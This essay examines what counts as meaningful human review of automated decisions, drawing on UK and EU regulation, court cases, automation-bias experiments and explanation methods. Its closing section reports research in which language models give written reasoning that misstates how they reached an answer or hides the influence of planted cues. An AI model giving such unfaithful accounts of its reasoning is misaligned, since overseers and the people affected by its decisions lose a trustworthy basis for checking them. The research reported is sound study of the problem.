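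Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who confirms every decision without reading it has had that opportunity, so those decisions could count as human, even though a bank's decisions confirmed in the same way could count as automated.

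For everyone else, the ICO proposed five criteria in its draft guidance of March 2026. Three concern the reviewer's position. He should be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A lender can document all three with a job description, a "reject" button and a training certificate, even if the loan officer has never used the button. The other two concern what the reviewer does. He should review the decision at a stage where his review actually affects the outcome, and consider the relevant data and factors.

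"Actual impact" makes better sense if it means that a person's review could have changed the result and would have done so if the facts had required it. Anna checked 1,000 correct outputs and rightly confirmed all of them. She changed no outcome, but it would be odd to call her involvement meaningless, since she would have stopped a wrong output.

The ICO's own example shows how hard this is to judge from outside. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats that as meaningful involvement. But suppose the clock was ten minutes fast, or the employer had moved the employee to a later shift. A manager who would have noticed either fact made the decision, while one who would have warned anyone with the same number of flags only confirmed the system's count. The employee could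 not tell from the warning letter which kind of manager had issued it.

Under the draft, reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. If the lender's officers examine one refusal in twenty, no person was involved in the other nineteen. The sample may still show that the model works well, which would be a sensible reason to rely on it, but the lender would have to treat the unexamined refusals as automated. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because the designers did their work before the workshop applied and couldn't have changed its result. An employee who only types in the figures doesn't make the decision human either.

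The ICO treats a simple preset rule as a human's decision, so the rules on automated decisions, including their safeguards, might not cover the lender's automatic refusal of bankrupt applicants. The refusal hurts an applicant as much as a bad score would, but the applicant would then need some other law to make the lender consider an objection.

A person must also be involved before the institution applies the decision to anyone. A careful appeal two months later may correct the outcome for the owner, but it doesn't make the first refusal a person's decision.

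The ICO is less strict about records than about timing. It says institutions "should" record how the human was involved, but "must" get the timing right. An officer who examined the workshop's accounts and wrote nothing down may have satisfied the other criteria, but the lender would struggle to prove it. A name and a time are not enough, because the record should show how he was involved.

None of this is final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May, and in August the legal publisher Mondaq reported that final guidance was due that summer and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, in 2027. No final version of the guidance appears to have come out by early October 2026. The older guidance stays in place until one does, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions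 on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), and is now responsible for finishing the work. Institutions evidently need the guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful involvement inconsistently, and the ICO's research on recruitment found employers automating decisions without realising it.

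### Better decisions and human decisions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation there, and the definition would be awkward to use as a legal test.

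A loan officer might read every file, phone every applicant and still be wrong more often than the model. He isn't rubber-stamping, because he makes the decisions himself and can explain them. But he makes the lender's decisions worse, so his oversight isn't meaningful by the EDPS's definition. An institution that wants fewer mistakes should care a great deal about that, though it is irrelevant to a court that has to find out whether a person decided.

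The EDPS also proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the institution should presume that the process is automated and organise its oversight accordingly. Courts could use this presumption more readily. One of the EDPS's examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, in northern England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one if an officer accepts a rating mainly because a system produced it.

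This presumption seems right as a starting point, because the institution knows how its staff work and the suspect does not. But it has to remain rebuttable. Anna also agreed with her system every time, and she should be able to rebut the presumption by showing what she checked.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

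Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), think Article 14 expects too much of the people it relies on. They have to monitor a system, detect and interpret its problems, intervene, and know when to stop it, even if they do not fully understand it. Schwemer and Koivisto fear that oversight may become an empty shell, and want evidence about when human involvement works instead of an assumption that it does. Their criticism is about whether people can do the job. But Article 14 is about what reviewers are able to do with a system, and even capable reviewers may not do it. A lender could give its officers excellent screens, training and authority, and they could still confirm every refusal without reading it.

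### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court had to consider whether an institution had made a decision if no person had made up his mind. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a letter with a lump sum he could pay to settle, and the letter indicated that the sum included the interest. He paid, but the office later maintained that he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a computer system that generated the letter from a template, and he had not checked the wording before it went out.

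Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no such conclusion, so the letter did not bind the tax office.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as authorities hand more of their work to computers. People arrange their affairs around official letters, and they cannot know what anyone was thinking before a letter was sent. In his view, an authority should not be able to disown something that looked in every way like its decision.

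The majority's view makes sense where a clerk's typing error produces nonsense. As a general rule it is uncomfortable, because the less an authority's staff think about what its system sends out, the more easily the authority can withdraw it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the affected person extra rights when human thought is absent, whereas in Mr Pintarich's case that absence took away a benefit he had paid for. Kerr's approach avoids this by making the authority answerable for what it sends, whether or not anyone deliberated, but it leaves open whether the authority can explain what it sent.

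### What a credit agency has to explain

Under the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much information this requires. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile-phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency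 had told her nothing more.

CK went back to court, where the judges appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient answer would contain. He said it should include her personal data as the agency had used them, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

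The CJEU held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Giving her a complicated formula would not achieve this. The national court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

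That comes close to asking for operative reasons. If an agency told the workshop's owner that she would have scored 0.58 without the unpaid debts on her record, she would see at once that the record was wrong, because she has no unpaid debts. Finding the error from the formula would take her much longer.

Trade secrets no longer provide a complete defence. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must take it to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The process can be slow; the CJEU ruled more than five years after the first court found in CK's favour.

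The judgment also leaves part of the refusal unexplained, because the phone operator, not the agency, set the threshold and chose what to do with the score.

### Explaining the role of the system

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions because it isn't limited to those that are solely automated. Douglas (2025) quotes the article in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*. It entitles people to a clear account of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this account, so a lender could not avoid the duty by pointing to an officer's signature. If the officer had only signed off on a score, the lender would have to explain that the score determined the outcome.

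Like Babic and colleagues, Douglas distrusts the tools that generate model explanations, so he doubts that such rights can work for complicated models. A wrong explanation may also create unwarranted trust. He would limit full automation to models whose steps people can trace, such as decision trees. He would not automate predictions that depend on what people choose to do, including, in his view, whether an applicant will default on a car loan.

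His doubts apply to explanations of the model. The lender can investigate the system's role in the procedure without a tool for explaining the model, by finding out who saw the application, which documents they opened and whether they ever depart from the score. It can therefore learn that nobody looked beyond the score of 0.31, even if the reason the model produced that score remains unknown.

Under US credit law, a lender must state its actual reasons whether or not an officer signed the decision, so the law avoids the question of who decided. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which remains in force. Only Congress can repeal the Act, though the CFPB can rewrite its own commentary.

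### Reasons on the record and thoughts in the mind

US courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganisation, and had based its order on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The Commission argued in court that its own experience justified the result, but the judges would not uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not relied on at the time. They required the agency's grounds to be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained".

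The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons of its own, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. An agency may therefore replace bad reasons with good ones, but it must decide the case again to do so.

*Chenery* is about the reasons an agency gives, while an older dispute, *Morgan v. United States*, was about whether the official had considered the evidence at all. Livestock agents in Kansas City challenged the maximum fees set by the Secretary of Agriculture, who they said had neither heard nor read the evidence. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence himself, although assistants may sift and summarise it for him. By the time the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted.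 The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned in this way, because courts should no more examine an official's mental processes than a judge's.

The official has a duty to consider the evidence, but the people he affects have little means of finding out whether he did. American judges presume that officials have done their work unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. The Amsterdam court took nearly the opposite approach when it expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done. The American rule protects officials from repeated cross-examination, which is a real danger when regulations have opponents with lawyers. The rule was also easier to defend when a long and well-argued statement of reasons meant that somebody in the agency had worked through the problem.

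Language models have weakened that connection. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, discuss a plan by the US DOGE Service, a cost-cutting unit, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a human to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

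Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that worked this way would probably break the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The Act requires an agency to consider public comments before it adopts a rule, and courts expect the agency to examine the relevant data. One appeals court has warned that relying on badly skewed staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments, and a language model's summary could be skewed too. The agency would also have to justify its choice of method, including how it prompted the model and tested the results, much as it must already defend a mathematical model. If it did none of this, a court might find that the agency had contrived its stated reasons to support a decision it had already made.

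Ascher and Lewis present this as provisional and concede that agencies may never go that far. DOGE's former general counsel has said human lawyers and policy experts still have substantial work to do, and the Environmental Protection Agency says people supervise its use of AI to sort comments. Ascher and Lewis leave open how the law would treat an official who uses a model heavily but does some of the thinking himself, which is probably the more common case.

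Courts could not detect the extreme version with the *Chenery* rule alone. The rule stops an agency from changing its reasons after it acts, but a language model can put reasons on the record beforehand, and they might be good enough to survive review. Complying with the rule does not show that any official held those reasons. The duty in *Morgan* applies to an official who considered nothing, but the 1941 ruling makes that hard to prove.

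Ascher and Lewis's most useful evidence comes from a work plan, which a judge can read without asking what an official was thinking. If the plan allows 12 minutes for a regulation or 40 seconds for a loan application, she may reasonably conclude that nobody could have considered the evidence. She can't conclude from a longer allowance, such as an hour, that somebody did consider it.

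## Experiments on people who review machine outputs

Experimenters control the machine's outputs, so they can find out what a reviewer would have done with a different file, which a court can rarely do. They give people a task, make some of the machine's answers wrong on purpose, and count how often people accept the wrong answers.

### How researchers measure automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The loan officer would make this error if he confirmed the 0.31 with the correct bank statements in front of him. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt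 them. If the software had recommended lending to the workshop, the officer might never have asked about the expiring contract. Errors of commission are easier to study because the experimenter only has to plant wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

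These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study that compared how 223 healthcare professionals did with and without recommendations. Correct recommendations helped them a great deal, but wrong ones reduced their accuracy to well below its unaided level.

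A full measurement also has to cover what reviewers do with correct outputs. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers change or reject. Then:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

An officer who overrode one output in ten at random would, on average, catch one error in ten. If 5% of the outputs were wrong, another officer could override just as many and catch every error, while rejecting about 5% of the correct outputs. Experimenters can tell the two officers apart because they know which outputs are wrong.

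### Trained doctors and flawed advice

Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to assess their answers critically. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

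*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound advice in three of the six cases, so if the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points on each. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

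The trial was small and had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. But it extends the older findings from image-reading software to language models and to people who had recently learned that such models make mistakes.

A later trial tested a way to help doctors notice the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 AI-trained physicians who worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

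Patients would benefit from that improvement, but it's less clear what it shows about the doctors' judgement. A doctor who sees a red light may go back to the patient's symptoms, or may instead trust the light more than ChatGPT. The light is part of M, the machine output, so if the doctor's answer changes only when the light changes, he is still just approving machine output.

Research with real patients has produced a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't. The two groups also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The researchers read this as strong evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot. However, a comparison of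 all the notes can't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Professionals with a discriminatory system

In medicine there is often a fairly clear right answer to check an output against, but in hiring and lending a reviewer ought to reject some outputs even when they predict performance well. In a 2023 experiment, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would reject such outputs.

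For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do a timed addition task and decide how much of a loan they would repay. They then trained models to predict the results from personal details. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

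Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some saw grades from a fair model, and some saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told them which kind of model they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

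The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But participants were no more likely to reject discriminatory advice than other advice, and their disagreement with the system didn't prevent discrimination. Summarizing the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

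In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a system, and for feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. They believed they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than software. They had little chance to show this in the experiment, because the researchers had deliberately limited the models to the same facts the professionals saw. The workshop's loan officer, by contrast, could phone the owner about her contract.

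The wording of an output can also affect whether reviewers follow a biased system. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. A lender could try showing its officers "repayments exceed spare cash" instead of "refuse".

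### When a human reviewer improves the result

Whether review improves decisions depends partly on what the reviewer can do that the machine can't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in units of their standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

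People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns with the same type of system. The AI was 73% accurate at recognising fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for people with AI. It was also 73% accurate at classifying birds, but people were 81% accurate and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

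They didn't find that explanations, displays of the system's confidence, or the type of participant made a significant difference. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, but some later results fit the pattern. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks, and other recent work suggests larger benefits when physicians have training or a workflow designed for collaboration. The 2024 average is therefore a poor guide to how well any particular arrangement will work.

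### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether showing people how an AI arrived at its answer would keep them from accepting wrong outputs. Participants worked on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people seldom study each explanation and instead take the fact that the system offers one as a sign that it is competent.

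Later work refined this finding. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) showed that explanations sometimes help people reject wrong outputs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this account. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. They received suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced this further. In both tasks, a person who knows where to look can check the answer quickly.

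Suppose the software lists "account conduct" as a factor that lowered the workshop's score. To check that, the loan officer has to read months of bank statements. If the software links to the two overdraft breaches, he can find out in a few minutes that one was the bank's own mistake. The link is useful because it leads him to evidence outside the output. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's risk profile doesn't give him that evidence, and it can mislead him. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

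### Reasons for choices that people never made

When a refused applicant complains, the lender will probably ask the officer why he agreed with the software. His answer may be detailed, sincere and wrong. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed how easily people give such answers.

Researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers found few differences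 between these explanations and those for genuine choices. They named the effect choice blindness.

The group later found the same effect outside the laboratory. Supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, and most didn't notice when they received the one they had rejected. In another experiment, people filled in a survey on moral questions, and the researchers then secretly reversed some of the statements. Many participants went on to argue for the opposite of the view they had marked.

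Critics can fairly object that little depends on a preference between two strangers' faces, and that few people expect a researcher to secretly swap the face they chose. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) raised a more important objection by repeating the experiment with an expert interviewer, who helped participants describe how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected about 80% of the swaps involving those choices. People may therefore have better access to their reasons than the original experiment suggests, if someone questions them carefully.

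A complaint hearing rarely resembles that kind of interview. The officer has to explain a refusal that is in front of him and has his name on it. If he only approved the score and then read the file before the hearing, he may sincerely believe that the expiring contract was his reason. Choice blindness shows that a fluent, sincere account doesn't prove he exercised judgement at 14:06, though it doesn't show that he is inventing the account. It also supports the view that a person's account of his reasons deserves no more automatic trust than a machine's.

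The lender can learn more from details the officer could have known only by checking at the time. If he sent a letter that morning asking the bank to correct the overdraft record, he must have opened the statements before he approved the refusal.

### Time, training, deciding first and writing reasons

Buçinca and colleagues tested what psychologists call cognitive forcing, ways of making people think before they accept an answer. They showed 199 online participants in the United States photographs of meals and asked them to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with explanations. In a quarter of the cases it missed the most important ingredient, which was visible on the plate.

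Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, 8% of those who saw everything immediately picked the right ingredient, compared with 27% across the three forcing designs. Among people without any AI, 49% picked the right ingredient, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

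Across all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. From these rounded averages, one can estimate that forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The two effects nearly cancelled out because a quarter of the outputs were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. This calculation is rough, but it shows why a lender judging a remedy has to consider the detection rate, how many correct outputs its officers will wrongly overrule, and how much each kind of mistake costs.

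Deciding before seeing the output has the most direct evidence of the four remedies, but it is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three designs, so their experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting for the output or clicking to see it. They cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. But *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing may sometimes make automation bias worse.

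People also dislike having to decide before they see the output. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher, Riva, who thinks professionals in medicine or law may accept the extra effort, but that users doing routine work typically abandon such systems. Much of a lender's work is routine. Still, deciding first leaves a dated answer that the output could not have influenced. That answer is useful evidence even if accuracy stays the same, unless officers type "refuse" every time just to reach the next screen.

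*More time* is harder to assess, because these experiments didn't compare reviewers who had different amounts of time to examine a whole case. The forcing designs that helped with the meals included a 30-second wait. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

These trials also can't show how much AI training helps, because they had no untrained group. Every physician in the Pakistani trial and the traffic-light trial had received training, as had all 60 in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The trials do show that a training certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors. To measure the benefit of training, a lender could train half of its officers first and test both halves on the same seeded errors.

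*Writing reasons* has the least support, since none of these experiments compared reviewers who had to write reasons with reviewers who did not. The requirement might make an officer open the file, but he could also just reword the software's explanation. Choice blindness gives grounds for caution about reasons that people write after they approve. An officer who writes his reasons before he sees the score can't base them on it, so it makes sense to combine this remedy with deciding first. A lender would still have to test whether the combination catches more errors.

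### From the laboratory to the office

Reviewers in these experiments saw far more errors than most office staff do. A quarter of the meal suggestions were wrong, as were 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the flawed set of medical recommendations. Someone who sees several obvious mistakes in an hour may become suspicious. A loan officer may see one in a month, after he has concluded from hundreds of correct outputs that checking is a waste of time.

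The sessions were also short. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the physicians finished in 75 minutes. Neither experiment can show how carefully someone reads the fortieth file of the day, or what happens to a reviewer's skills after three years of mostly agreeing with a system. In an office with a daily target, time spent on the workshop's bank statements leaves less time for other cases.

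Participants risked almost nothing by disagreeing. Those in the meal experiment earned $2.50, with a small bonus for the top performer in each batch. A loan officer who overrides a refusal may have to explain himself if the loan goes bad. If he wrongly confirms a refusal, he will probably never hear about it, because the applicant goes elsewhere. The EDPS notes that staff may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. Having a bonus or promotion at stake could strengthen that fear.

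Real work can also make people more careful. Officers may know their customers, answer to a professional body or have a colleague who spots the mistake. An experiment with strangers and invented cases removes these protections along with the pressures. It can show that capable people accept wrong outputs under certain conditions, but a bank can't assume that its own staff would make errors at the same rate.

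## Tests of the explanations that systems give of themselves

A lender whose officers merely approve scores may try to answer a refused applicant with an explanation the software produced, instead of the lender's own reasons. Before the lender relies on that explanation, somebody has to check that it accurately describes the model, because it can sound sensible and still be wrong.

### Dividing up a score of 0.31

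Feature attribution divides a score among the pieces of information that went into it. It needs a baseline, because a feature can only raise or lower a score relative to something. Suppose the lender compares the workshop with a typical applicant, which has six years of accounts and no overdraft breaches, pays 90% of its bills on time, and wants to borrow a tenth of its annual sales. The model gives this applicant 0.60. If f is the model, x the workshop's data, x′ the baseline and each φ the contribution of one feature, the contributions must add up to the difference between the two scores:

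φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + φ₄ = f(x) − f(x′) = 0.31 − 0.60 = −0.29

SHAP, one of the leading methods, takes its rule for dividing the difference from game theory. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice orders it, the ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob orders it, the ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs another 5. Each pays the average of the amounts they add in the two cases, so Alice pays 7.50 and Bob pays 12.50.

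The software can treat the workshop's features in the same way. Replacing the typical applicant's six years of accounts with the workshop's two lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.50. If the workshop's two overdraft breaches are entered first, the score falls to 0.53, and the short history then lowers it by 0.20, to 0.33. The order matters because this invented model penalises breaches more heavily in young firms. Averaged over the two orders, the effect is −0.15 for the short history and −0.12 for the breaches. The other two features have the same effect in any order.

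| Feature | Typical applicant | Workshop | Contribution against the typical applicant (0.60) | Contribution against a typical young firm (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of accounts | 6 | 2 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Overdraft breaches | 0 | 2 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Loan as a share of annual sales | 10% | 20% | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Bills paid on time | 90% | 97% | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Total | | | −0.29 | −0.19 |

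The last column changes only the baseline, to an otherwise typical firm with two years of accounts. Both columns are correct and lead to 0.31, but the short history is the main problem in the first and plays no part in the second. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in neural networks, where a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

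The method also needs a rule for leaving a feature out. The calculation above replaces each omitted feature with its baseline value. Another version uses the model's average prediction for firms that share the features already entered. If young firms often breach their overdrafts, this version shifts some of the attribution from the breaches to the short history. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent. It concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and recommends that anyone who reports an attribution also report its assumptions.

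*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed about the same output. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction in that research was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically. They also cite a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so waiting for the right method won't help the lender. The lender can at least choose its method and baseline before any complaint arrives, so that nobody picks the version that looks best for a particular refusal.

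### What would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the output. With six years of accounts, the workshop would have scored 0.51, and the software would have recommended the loan. Without the overdraft breaches, the workshop would have scored 0.48, just under the threshold. If it had also requested £20,000 instead of £40,000, it would have scored 0.54.

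All of these statements are true of the model, but they are not equally useful to the owner, and the lender decides which one to send. If she receives the first, she can only wait four years, whereas the last would give her something she can do now.

She couldn't have worked them out from the attribution table. Removing the breaches would raise her score to 0.48, not the 0.43 implied by their attribution of −0.12. That attribution is an average over different orders, not the effect of changing that one fact and keeping the rest. Sarpong and Commey consider this confusion between attributions and effects a major source of misinterpretation. A counterfactual is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again.

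Neither kind of explanation shows why a feature should count. Having only two years of accounts may lower a firm's score because young firms fail more often, or because the model learned from a period when the lender's officers lent to young firms only if the officers were desperate for business. The table would look the same in both cases. It would also look the same if the lender's board had promised to support new firms and didn't know that their age counted against them.

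### When a language model writes the reasons

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring software with a language model that reads the whole application, writes a page of reasoning and then makes a recommendation. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It looks much more like the reasons file than a table of contributions does, and it can include the expiring contract if the contract is in the application.

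*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's written reasoning as faithful if its steps affect the answer and it includes every factor critical to that answer. It needn't describe every internal calculation. This is close to asking for the model's operative reasons, which the paper argues written reasoning often fails to provide. In one of the paper's examples, researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it worked partly by a kind of lookup, which gave the rough sum of two numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one.

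Few institutions can trace a model's internal activity, so most tests examine only its inputs and outputs. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before they answer. He asked each question first on its own and then with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If a model switched to the cued answer, he counted the cue as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that influence.

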